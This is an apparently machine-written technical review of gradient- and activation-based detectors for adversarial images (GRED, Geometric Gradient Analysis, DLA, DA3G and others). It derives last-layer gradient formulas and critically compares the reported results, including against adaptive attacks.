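If $L_0$ is the lowest loss at which the model misclassifies the image $x$, the distance to the nearest adversarial image is roughly $(L_0 - L(x)) / \|\nabla_x L(x)\|$. An image with a large input gradient is therefore easy to attack. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* adds the hypothesis that attacks tend to move images into regions where this gradient is large, unless the attacker deliberately avoids them.

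The detector in that paper is the simple threshold from the first section. It rejects a CIFAR-10 image if the norm of the gradients of the model's outputs exceeds 2.45. It uses the gradients of the outputs rather than the loss because computing the loss would require a label. The detector caught nearly all PGD images but few from a Carlini-Wagner attack designed to evade it.

The threshold also caught every image from the Boundary attack, which uses only the model's predicted class and no gradients. An attack can therefore produce an image with a long gradient without using gradients itself. The long gradient seems to come from the image's position just across a decision boundary. All the attacks in this test, including PGD, stopped altering each image once the model misclassified it.

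The evasive attack also targeted the detector only approximately. It added a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, while the detector measured the gradients of the outputs. A penalty that matched the detector's measurements more closely might have evaded detection even more often.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, kept the location of the sensitive pixels, which a single norm discards. They took the input gradient of the loss for the predicted class, removed the signs, and trained a convolutional network on the result to separate clean images from adversarial ones. They trained a second network to do this from the image itself. For each input, their detector, GRED, uses the output of whichever network has higher confidence. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector; guessing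 would score 50%. DDN is another attack that looks for a small l2 change.

| Attack | Gradient map alone | Image alone | GRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD | 50.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepFool | 95.4% | 50.3% | 95.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 50.3% | 95.8% |
| DDN | 96.6% | 50.5% | 96.6% |

The gradient map failed against PGD, although the simple threshold had caught 96% of PGD images. The most likely reason is that PGD stopped at the first misclassification in the earlier test but used its full budget in this one. Li and colleagues give a related explanation, that PGD and FGSM limit the l-infinity norm and make larger changes overall, which leaves the gradients looking like those of clean images. Keeping the whole map did not help, because a confident prediction shrinks all of its entries together. But the larger changes were easy to find in the pixels,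 so each network caught attacks that the other missed.

Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, and for targeted ones they used the combined function $G$ of Carlini and Wagner. They counted an attack as defeated if it succeeded on fewer than half of the images. By this standard GRED defeated targeted PGD, although between 44% and 49% of those attacks got past both the classifier and the detector. Three attacks succeeded more often than not:

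- untargeted DDN on MNIST, with 94% success, though the average l2 change rose from 0.8 to 10.3;
- untargeted DeepFool on CIFAR-10, with 73%, and a rise from 0.29 to 0.65;
- targeted DDN on CIFAR-10, with 100%, and a rise from 0.45 to 0.62.

Li and colleagues argue that the first two should be discounted because people can see the changes, and the third because it took 40 hours instead of one. But those 40 hours covered 10,000 images, or about 14 seconds each, which would hardly deter an attacker. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 32% of the same CIFAR-10 images. Since DDN succeeded on all of them with a small change to each image, the Carlini-Wagner search must have missed solutions.

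### Comparing directions

The length of a gradient depends heavily on the model's confidence, which an attacker can control. Two methods from 2021 use only directions. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that applies one small step of the FGSM attack to the input and records how the output of a late layer changes. The paper calls the direction of this change the adversarial gradient direction, though it is a direction in the layer's outputs and not itself a gradient.

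The detector does the same for a copy of the input with random changes to at most three pixels, and for the input's nearest neighbour among clean reference images of the predicted class. It then measures the angles between the three directions. A clean input's direction should be close to the other two, while an adversarial input's should differ from both because the input really belongs to another class.

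Wu and colleagues repeat this for the four most probable classes, which gives twelve angles per layer. They pass the angles from two layers to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Using several classes helps because an attack fits the image closely to one wrong class, and the angles for that class can look normal. On CIFAR-10, the AUC against FGSM rose from 0.94 with one class to over 0.99 with four.

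Across five attacks, the average AUC was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training the random forest only on FGSM barely changed most results. The largest drop, from 0.91 to 0.84, was against Carlini-Wagner on one of the ImageNet networks.

Against an adaptive attacker, the AUC on 1,000 ImageNet images fell to about 0.63 with four classes and to between 0.53 and 0.61 with one. The attacker used PGD to fool the classifier and raise all the similarity scores at once, and could change each pixel by up to about 25 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 16 in the ordinary ImageNet tests. Wu and colleagues point out that a simpler detector did worse, at 0.53, and that the attack now fooled the classifier on only 54% to 60% of images. The extra goal did make the attack harder, but a detector with an AUC of 0.63 would be of little use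 because catching most attacks would also mean flagging a large share of clean images.

In the same year, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, dealt with the missing label by computing the input gradient of the loss once for each class, as if that class were correct. Their method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and calculates the cosine between every pair of the resulting vectors. On clean images, the gradients for the classes that the model did not predict point in similar directions, and the gradient for the predicted class points the opposite way. This pattern is weaker on adversarial images.

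The softmax formula helps to explain this. With label $i$, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_i = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is nearly certain of class $k$, the gradient for any other label $i$ is close to $\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_i$. These gradients all contain the term $\nabla_x z_k$, so they align when that term outweighs the rest. The gradient for label $k$ itself is a weighted sum of the opposite differences, $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_k$. It becomes very short as confidence grows but still has a direction. High confidence alone therefore does not prevent this method from detecting an attack, although it does prevent detection by the gradient's norm.

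A ten-class model gives 45 cosines for each image, one for each pair of classes. Geometric Gradient Analysis groups them by whether the pair includes the predicted class, then computes five statistics for each group, such as the mean and standard deviation. This reduces the 30,720 gradient signs for a CIFAR-10 image to ten numbers. These numbers omit which classes had conflicting gradients and which pixels caused the conflict. An outlier detector trained only on clean images uses them to flag adversarial images, so the method cannot overfit to a particular attack during training. The method needs a backward pass for every class, but on CIFAR-100 the AUC stayed at 0.98 when it used only the ten most probable of the 100 classes.

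With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the method caught 99% of PGD images on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100. It did about as well against an attack that stops at the decision boundary. A detector based on the model's confidence caught 97.5% of these boundary images on CIFAR-10 but none of the PGD images. Schwinn and colleagues had also tried a geometric test that used only the predicted class's gradient. It worked somewhat on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and an adaptive attacker could evade it.

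Schwinn and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks on the full method. Two were targeted versions of PGD, which they thought might restore the normal pattern by pushing the image deep into one class. The method still caught 90% to 98% of these images. The third, the cosine similarity attack, directly maximised the average cosine between the classes that the model did not predict. This attack requires second derivatives, so they replaced the network's ReLU activation functions, which have a kink at zero, with a smooth alternative. The method caught only 70% to 72% of the images from this attack.

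However, the cosine attack rarely fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 1,354 of 10,000 images, and about 410 of those also escaped detection. Targeted PGD succeeded on all 10,000, and the better of the two targeted PGD attacks escaped detection on 9.7% of them, or about 970. The corresponding counts for the cosine attack and targeted PGD were about 160 and 460 on MNIST, and about 240 and 310 on CIFAR-100. An attack aimed at the detector should do at least as well as one that ignores the detector's score, so the cosine attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

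Schwinn and colleagues warn that their method may suffer from gradient masking and invite others to design better attacks. As evidence against masking, they plotted the average cosine around an MNIST image and found a smooth surface that an attacker could follow. But the method keeps only the signs of the gradients, and the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to drop the sign function or replace it with a smooth substitute, as Athalye and colleagues did for rounding.

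In their 2020 paper on GraN, Lust and Condurache proposed replacing the norms and the logistic regression with more powerful procedures. In the 2021 paper on Geometric Gradient Analysis, Schwinn and colleagues proposed training a detector on the full table of cosines. Both proposals involve learning more of the detector from data. DA3G, also from 2021, uses no hand-made summary and feeds the raw last-layer gradient to a second network.

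## What the gradient of the last layers contains

A classifier's last layer computes the logits by multiplying its incoming activations by a weight matrix and adding biases. The layer is simple enough that its gradient has an exact formula, which shows what an alarm model gains from the gradient's raw entries compared with its norm.

### The gradient as a product

Let $h$ be the vector of activations that enter the last layer. The logit of class $k$ is

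$$z_k = \sum_j W_{kj} h_j + b_k$$

where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the biases. The predicted class serves as the label, with one-hot vector $e$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z_k$ is then $p_k - e_k$, the starting point of backpropagation. A small increase in $W_{kj}$ raises $z_k$ by $h_j$ times that amount and leaves the other logits alone, so the chain rule gives

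$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kj}} = (p_k - e_k)\, h_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = (p - e)\, h^\top$$

This is an outer product with one row per class and one column per activation. Each entry is an error times an activation. The gradient for the biases is $p - e$.

Suppose that $h = (1, 2)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. The errors are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -0.8 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

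The gradient's l1 norm is 2.4. If the activations stay the same but the network is more confident, with $p = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001)$, the errors are (−0.002, 0.001, 0.001) and the norm is 0.012, 200 times smaller.

The norm follows a general rule. The predicted class has an error of size $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability, and the probabilities of the other classes add up to the same amount. Therefore

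$$\|\nabla_W L\|_1 = 2\,(1 - p_{\max})\, \|h\|_1$$

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) derives the same identity. So the norm of this layer's gradient depends only on the network's confidence and the total size of the activations.

The raw entries keep much more information than the norm. Every row is a scaled copy of $h$, so it preserves the pattern of activations, and its scale shows how strongly that class competes with the predicted one. If $h$ comes from a ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, only the predicted class's row can have negative entries. An alarm model can therefore learn which activation patterns are normal for each class. It could flag an input classified as a turtle if its activations resemble those of whales, even if the norm is unremarkable.

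Different combinations of confidence and activation size can produce the same weight gradient. Probabilities of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) with activations of (2, 4) produce the same six entries as the first example. The bias gradient separates the two cases because it contains only the errors.

### One layer back

Suppose that the layer before has weights $V$ and incoming activations $g$, and that a ReLU turns its results into $h$. Each neuron $j$ in this layer affects every logit through the weights $W_{kj}$, so its error is a weighted sum of the output errors. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero has no effect on the loss, and its error is zero. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest, the gradient is

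$$\nabla_V L = \left[\, m \odot W^\top (p - e) \,\right] g^\top$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If an active neuron has weights of 2, 1 and 0 to the three classes, its error in the first example is 2 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = −0.5. In the confident example it is −0.003. If the neuron is inactive, the gradient for all its incoming weights is zero in both cases.

This is again an outer product of errors and activations. The new terms are $g$ and the mask, which only shows whether each entry of $h$ is positive. The gradients of earlier fully connected layers have the same form, while the gradient of a convolutional layer is a sum of such products over all positions in the image.

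### Confident mistakes

The gradient of the whole network shrinks along with $1 - p_{\max}$. Once the top logit is well ahead, each further unit of lead divides $1 - p_{\max}$ by about 2.7. On a ten-class network, the Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of $\kappa = 10$ reduces $1 - p_{\max}$ to about 0.0004 or less.

Larger activations do not make up for this. If the layer in the example has no biases, multiplying $h$ by ten also multiplies the logits by ten. The probability of the first class then rises from 0.6 to 0.999, and the norm falls from 2.4 to 0.06. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the top logit leads the others by about 20, the computer rounds the top probability to 1 and the predicted class's row of the gradient becomes exactly zero.

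When a network is very confident, its gradient is tiny whether its answer is right or wrong. A well-trained network is very confident about most clean images, so a detector cannot treat a tiny gradient alone as suspicious. This is probably why DA3G did worst on PGD images. Dividing the gradient by its length would restore the pattern of $h$, unless the gradient is so small that rounding has destroyed the pattern, but it would also remove the information about confidence.

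GraN struggled on MNIST in particular. Lust and Condurache suggest that this is because a network trained on such simple images relies on a few features, which an attack can easily change, so the gradient stays low. In photographs, other features still support a different class and keep that class's logit high enough that $1 - p_{\max}$ does not vanish.

With the uniform label of Huang and colleagues, the errors are $p_k - 1/C$, and the norms in the two examples become 1.6 and 4.0, which reverses their order. With any label, the layer's gradient is still an error vector multiplied by the same $h$.

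### Do gradients add anything to activations?

Because a trained network's weights are fixed, $h$ determines the logits, the probabilities and therefore the entire last-layer gradient. With 512 incoming activations and ten classes, this gradient has 5,130 entries, including the biases, and all of them can be computed from the activations without backpropagation. An adaptive attacker can use the same formula to differentiate through the detector. Similarly, $g$ is enough to compute the gradients of the last two layers. These gradients cannot contain information that the activations lack, and they shrink when the network is very confident, while the activations do not.

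A gradient that only rearranges the information in the activations can still make it easier to use. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) looks for images from unfamiliar categories by placing an artificial "unfamiliar" point among the activations of the last hidden layer and computing the gradient of a loss with respect to that point. This gradient is the probability that the image belongs to the point, multiplied by the direction from the point to the image's activations. The activations therefore determine this gradient too, but comparing images by gradient changes which ones are neighbours. In a two-dimensional plot for CIFAR-10, the gradients separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly than the activations did.

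Huang and colleagues had noticed that their score was a product of two terms, and they tested each term alone on large photographs. The size of the activations gave an AUC of 0.75, the output errors gave 0.82, and the product gave 0.86. They took this as evidence for using gradients, which combine both kinds of information. Igoe and colleagues concluded instead that the gradient is unnecessary if the score is the product of two numbers that the network has already computed.

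Igoe and colleagues tested this on networks trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, using each of the other two datasets as unfamiliar images. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet, using four collections of unfamiliar photographs. The table gives the average AUC for some of their scores. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all classes, and ExGrad is the average gradient norm over all labels, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each label.

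| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy × l1 norm of $h$ | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| Gradient norm with uniform label | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |

In both settings, the best score used no gradients. On the small datasets, its lead over ExGrad was slight compared with the variation between dataset pairs. On ImageNet, energy times activation size beat the uniform-label gradient norm on all four collections. Both scores depend on activation size, and no score based on outputs alone did as well as either, so the activations mattered there.

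Igoe and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation of why gradient detectors work, which is that an unfamiliar input needs features the network has not learned. If that were right, gradients from the whole network should work better than those from the last layer, because most of the network extracts features. To test this, they designed a score that adds one training image per class to the loss, so that the network could not reduce the loss just by changing its answer to a single image. The average AUC was 0.925 with the last layer and 0.787 with the whole network. The gap came entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network score was no better than guessing. On the other four pairs both versions averaged 0.93, so including the deeper gradients brought no benefit.

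These experiments compared norms and similar summaries. The derivation extends the argument to the raw entries of the last layer, but $h$ does not determine the gradients of earlier layers, so their raw entries could still be useful. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the gradient of the whole network in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They differentiated the energy, which requires no label, and projected the gradient's millions of entries onto the main directions of the training gradients, leaving between 10 and 1,000 numbers. They fed these numbers to existing detection methods and compared them with ordinary activations or outputs.

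On ImageNet, the gradients usually did better than the activations. With ReAct, a method that caps unusually large values, they raised the average AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 on all four networks. With energy, they did slightly worse on one network. The headline result, a rise from 0.933 to 0.955 on the ResNet50 network, depends heavily on Places, a collection of scene photographs on which the gradients scored a perfect 1.000. No other network came near that score on Places, and on SUN, another collection of scenes, the gradients did worse than the activations. Without Places, the two averages on ResNet50 are 0.938 and 0.939.

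The results on CIFAR-10 were closer. Activations gave an AUC of 0.958, gradients 0.963 and both together 0.968. The improvement from combining them suggests that the whole-network gradient contains information that the last hidden layer does not. This information may simply come from the activations of earlier layers, which are factors in that gradient but which the activation-based detectors did not use. For several of the methods, Wu and colleagues also trained a new output layer on the gradients, so the gradients were not the only difference.

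The directions of the gradients contained information that their norms did not. On CIFAR-10, projecting the gradients onto 200 directions removed about 8% of the length for a typical test image, but 87% for pictures of house numbers.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier layers added little to estimates of a network's uncertainty. The study treated the network as a linear function of its weights, sampled many plausible sets of weights and measured how much the outputs varied. One version of the method varied all the weights, and the other varied only those of the last layer. The second version needs only the activations $h$, because these are the derivatives of the logits with respect to the last layer's weights.

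Wilson and colleagues found no practical difference between using gradients from the last layer and from all layers on regression tasks, image classification (including the detection of unfamiliar images) or film reviews. On the reviews, the AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.82 with the last layer and 0.84 with all layers, a gap within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took about a tenth of the time. Their method uses gradients of the outputs rather than the loss, so their result does not directly contradict Wu and colleagues.

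None of these comparisons involved an attacker. Unlike an unfamiliar image, an adversarial image has been optimised to produce a particular output, and the attack may disturb the activations in ways that do not show in the network's confidence. *GradID* (2025) does detect adversarial images, using gradients from only the final layer or last few layers, and reports almost no loss of separation from clean images. This supports using late layers, but does not show whether the gradients are better than the activations they are computed from. A direct test would train the same kind of alarm model on the gradients and on the activations, as *DA3G* (2021) did.

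## 2021: DA3G feeds raw last-layer gradients to a second network

DA3G has the same structure as DLA, an earlier detector from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied security. Both train similar alarm models, but DA3G uses the target model's gradients instead of its activations. The DA3G paper compares the two detectors in side-by-side tests.

### DLA reads activations

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) took the idea for *DLA* from software testing. Testers of ordinary programs measure which lines of code run, and some testers of neural networks similarly measure which neurons a set of inputs activates. Sperl and colleagues suspected that adversarial inputs activate unusual combinations of neurons, and that this would show in the dense layers. In a dense (or fully connected) layer, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Image classifiers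 usually end with one or more dense layers.

Setting up DLA takes three steps:

1. The defender attacks the trained target model with a known method and collects adversarial versions of the training images.
2. The target model processes clean and adversarial images, and the defender records the activations of all its dense layers as one long list per image.
3. The alarm model learns to tell the lists from clean images apart from those of adversarial ones.

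The target model does not change, so its accuracy on clean images stays the same. The alarm model has five hidden layers with 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 neurons. Sperl and colleagues used this design for all their image classifiers and recommended training a separate alarm model for each attack.

DLA's results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught). With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67. On MNIST, DLA scored 0.98 or 0.99 against each of five attacks. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.82 to 0.86 against FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, but only 0.73 against Carlini-Wagner. Its alarm models for CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged 22% of clean images on average and missed 16% of adversarial ones.

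Part of this performance came from detecting noise. When Sperl and colleagues added harmless noise as strong as the attacker's changes to some of the clean MNIST images, the F1 score against FGSM fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

They also tried to train an alarm model to recognise the target model's ordinary mistakes on clean images, and failed. They took this as evidence that adversarial inputs leave a pattern of their own. But GraN had detected ordinary mistakes fairly well, and DLA's failure could also be explained by a shortage of examples. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classified every training image correctly, leaving no mistakes to learn from, and the two main MNIST networks classified about 97% of theirs correctly.

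DLA's results on held-out attacks were uneven. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one target model, KerasExC, a small convolutional network from the Keras library's example code. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Alarm model trained on | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on PGD | Tested on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| PGD | 84% | 84% | 58% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 66% | 67% | 74% |

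Training on DeepFool worked as well against PGD as training on PGD did, but neither helped much against Carlini-Wagner. This is surprising because DeepFool normally has more in common with Carlini-Wagner than with PGD. Sperl and colleagues give no perturbation budget for PGD, so their PGD images may have ended up near the decision boundary, as DeepFool images do.

### From activations to gradients

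Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *DA3G*, asked whether the same arrangement would work if the target model's activations were unavailable. DA3G handles each input in five steps:

1. The target model, with its weights frozen, classifies the input.
2. DA3G treats the predicted class as the correct label and computes the loss.
3. Backpropagation gives the parameter gradient of the target model's last two layers.
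4. The alarm model receives every entry of this gradient and returns one number, which should be higher for more suspicious inputs.
5. If the number exceeds a threshold, DA3G raises an alarm.

The alarm model is a dense network with layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons and a single output neuron. It uses the SELU activation function, a variant of ReLU that gives limited negative outputs for negative inputs instead of zero. The model is trained by supervised learning on the gradients of inputs labeled as clean or adversarial. Most tests used 40,000 adversarial inputs for training and 500 passes over the training data.

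The description of DA3G doesn't make clear whether the training gradients use the images' correct classes or the classes that the target model predicts. Schulze and colleagues remark that the gradients are easy to compute during training because the correct classes are known. But using the correct classes for adversarial images would be a mistake, because the target model gives the correct class of such an image a low probability. The gradient would therefore be large, and the alarm model would learn to rely on a difference that disappears at run time. DA3G's high test scores suggest that the training gradients also used the predicted class.

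GraN reduced the gradient of a whole CIFAR-10 network to 34 numbers. DA3G's input is much larger, even for a small target model such as LeNet5, a 1990s convolutional network that ends in dense layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons. The last two layers have 10,164 and 850 weights and biases, so the alarm model receives 11,014 numbers and needs more than a million weights in its first layer alone.

Schulze and colleagues argue that the raw gradient keeps all the available information, some of which a hand-made summary would discard. In TU Delft's talk announcement, *Cyber Security Webinar by Jan-Philipp Schulze MSc* (2022), Schulze adds that learning from raw gradients makes the method easy to apply in other fields.

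However, the 11,014 entries for LeNet5 are all determined by the 120 activations that enter the second-to-last layer. DLA reads those 120 directly, along with the 84 and 10 activations that the last two layers output. DA3G's alarm model therefore receives no information about LeNet5 that DLA's doesn't already receive in another form.

Anyone who has the last layer's weight and bias gradients can also recover its incoming activations by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradients, unless the output errors are too close to zero. This weakens the case for DA3G as a substitute when activations are unavailable.

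### Attacks that the alarm model knows

Schulze and colleagues tested DA3G on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes and shoes. The attackers did not know about the detector and tried to cause any misclassification. They used PGD and DeepFool in both the l2 and l-infinity norms, and Carlini-Wagner in the l2 norm. Every attack fooled the unprotected target models on all images.

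The stated perturbation budgets seem to have their norms swapped, and they make sense the other way round. They are 0.3 in the l2 norm and 4.0 in the l-infinity norm for the two greyscale datasets, and 0.03 and 0.9 for CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an l-infinity budget of 4.0 would allow any change to a pixel. An l2 budget of 0.3 would be too small for attacks that always succeed on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of about 2.

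Besides DLA, the comparison included *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which uses neither raw activations nor parameter gradients. It sets one pixel value at a time to zero and scores that value's contribution to the prediction by how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The scores vary more on adversarial images, so the detector measures their interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It repeats this for neurons in several layers and combines the results with a logistic regression. ML-LOO is slow because even a small MNIST digit requires 784 extra runs of the target model.

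The table shows each detector's AUC against the same attack it trained on. Where scores differ between the attacks in a column, the table shows the lowest and highest. KerasExM is another small Keras network, and ResNet is a deeper, 20-layer convolutional network.

| Images and target model | Attack | DA3G | DLA | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | PGD | 0.93–0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91–0.98 |
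| MNIST, KerasExM | PGD | 0.93–0.94 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00 |
| | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet5 | PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST, KerasExM | PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93–0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, KerasExC | PGD | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81–0.82 |
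| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73–0.78 |

DA3G was at least as good as the other two detectors against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on every network, but it was the worst of the three against PGD on MNIST. Its large lead over ML-LOO may be partly because Schulze and colleagues, to save time, let ML-LOO use only the last two layers of each target model. In its original tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, ML-LOO reached an AUC of 0.99 against DeepFool after training only on Carlini-Wagner. The restricted version scored 0.73 to 0.74 against DeepFool on a ResNet, even though it had trained on that attack.

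DLA's scores suggest that these tests were fairly easy. KerasExM has only one dense layer, with ten output neurons. If DLA read only dense layers here, as in 2019, its alarm model received ten numbers per image and still scored 0.98 to 1.00. The target model's confidence may have been enough to detect the attacks, because it is usually low on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images.

Schulze and colleagues did not test GraN, Gradient Similarity or a detector based on confidence, so their results do not show that raw gradient entries work better than norms or angles. GraN had reached an AUC of 1.00 against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 with its 34 numbers, although on a different network.

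The tests with unaware attackers also report only AUC, not the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner asked for.

### How many examples the alarm model needs

Schulze and colleagues also trained one alarm model for each target model on a mixture of all the attacks, using between 100 and 40,000 adversarial inputs. The AUC on the same mixture rose as follows:

| Adversarial training inputs | Lowest AUC (target model) | Highest AUC (target model) |
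|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 (MNIST, KerasExM) | 0.72 (Fashion-MNIST, KerasExM) |
| 1,000 | 0.79 (CIFAR-10, KerasExC) | 0.89 (MNIST, KerasExM) |
| 10,000 | 0.89 (CIFAR-10, KerasExC) | 0.98 (three networks) |
| 40,000 | 0.93 (CIFAR-10, KerasExC) | 0.99 (three networks) |

With 100 examples, DA3G was only slightly better than guessing on some networks. This is a drawback of using raw entries, because a network with a million weights in its first layer needs many examples to learn which entries matter. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on just 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals.

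On KerasExC, the AUC was still rising between 10,000 and 40,000 examples, and it ended below the 0.97 to 0.98 that separate alarm models had reached for single attacks. On the other networks, the mixture made little difference. An operator who does not know which attack to expect could therefore use a single alarm model, if the mixture contains the right kinds of attack.

### Attacks missing from the training data

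In the held-out tests, the alarm model was trained on two of the three attack types and tested on the third. The table gives the AUC on the type left out, with both norms of PGD and DeepFool counted together.

| Images and target model | PGD left out | DeepFool left out | Carlini-Wagner left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, KerasExM | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
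| Fashion-MNIST, KerasExM | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, KerasExC | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The high scores in the last two columns are weak evidence that DA3G can detect unfamiliar attacks, because an alarm model trained on DeepFool has already trained on examples much like Carlini-Wagner's, and vice versa. PGD was the only held-out attack that differed substantially from the training attacks, and DA3G did little better than chance at detecting it. Schulze and colleagues write in their abstract that DA3G "reliably detects known as well as unknown attacks", but this is true only for unknown attacks that resemble known ones.

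They had already noticed in the first test that PGD images on MNIST produced gradients close to zero, because the target model was very confident about them. Since DA3G detected PGD well on the other two datasets, they concluded that the weakness was probably specific to MNIST, whose simple, well-separated classes encourage confident predictions.

The held-out results contradict this. Without PGD in the training data, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.59 to 0.63 on CIFAR-10, no better overall than on MNIST. Schulze and colleagues attribute these failures to the nearly vanishing gradients of PGD images, so the cause they had linked to MNIST affected all three datasets. The only difference on MNIST was that training on PGD did not fully solve the problem.

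Suppose, for example, that the target model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.98 on a typical clean image, 0.55 on a Carlini-Wagner image and 0.9999 on a PGD image. The output errors for that class have magnitudes of 0.02, 0.45 and 0.0001. An alarm model trained only on clean and Carlini-Wagner images can succeed by flagging large gradients. This rule ranks the PGD image as the least suspicious of the three, which may explain why two of the AUCs fell below 0.5.

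If the training data includes PGD examples, the alarm model can also learn that an unusually small gradient may signal an attack. That should work on Fashion-MNIST, where the target models classify about 91% of clean images correctly and are presumably less confident about many of them. On MNIST, where they classify about 99% correctly, most clean images probably produce tiny gradients too.

A detector that flags both unusually large and unusually small gradients can miss those in between, so an attacker could aim for a level of confidence typical of clean images. Schulze and colleagues did not test this, but Yang and colleagues tested it on other detectors. They ran Carlini-Wagner on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with margins chosen at random between 1 and 29, which spread the model's confidence over roughly the same range as for clean images. Even after training on such images, three older detectors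 that use activations reached an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65, and ML-LOO reached 0.84. An attacker can produce these images without knowing anything about the detector.

The same detectors also did better than DA3G against PGD, an attack they had not been trained on. After training only on Carlini-Wagner, the three older detectors scored 0.75 to 0.82 against PGD and ML-LOO scored 0.88, compared with 0.63 for DA3G on its own CIFAR-10 ResNet. This comparison is rough because the attack settings may have differed. ML-LOO also caught only 21% of the PGD images at a false positive rate of 1%.

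Schulze and colleagues recommend training DA3G on PGD together with either DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. DA3G then detects these three attacks with AUCs of at least 0.91 in every combination. But the defender has to anticipate the kind of attack, which detecting unknown attacks was meant to make unnecessary.

### What the gradients gained

DA3G and DLA used alarm models of the same design in the first test, so comparing their scores nearly isolates the effect of the input. Across the 30 combinations of six networks and five attacks, DA3G had the higher AUC in 12, DLA in eight, and they tied in ten. DA3G led by at most 0.02 and DLA by up to 0.07. The average AUC was 0.987 for DA3G and 0.992 for DLA.

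DA3G had a small advantage only against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the attacks that tend to leave large gradients. Against PGD, DLA had the advantage of receiving the activation pattern at full strength. DA3G also needed a backward pass for every input, and its alarm model trained for 500 epochs, compared with 50 for DLA's.

DLA had improved since 2019, when its accuracy against Carlini-Wagner on KerasExC was 74%. The newer version had an AUC of 0.97 against the same attack. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. The target models, attack settings and alarm model's design had also changed, and these changes together apparently mattered far more than the choice between activations and gradients.

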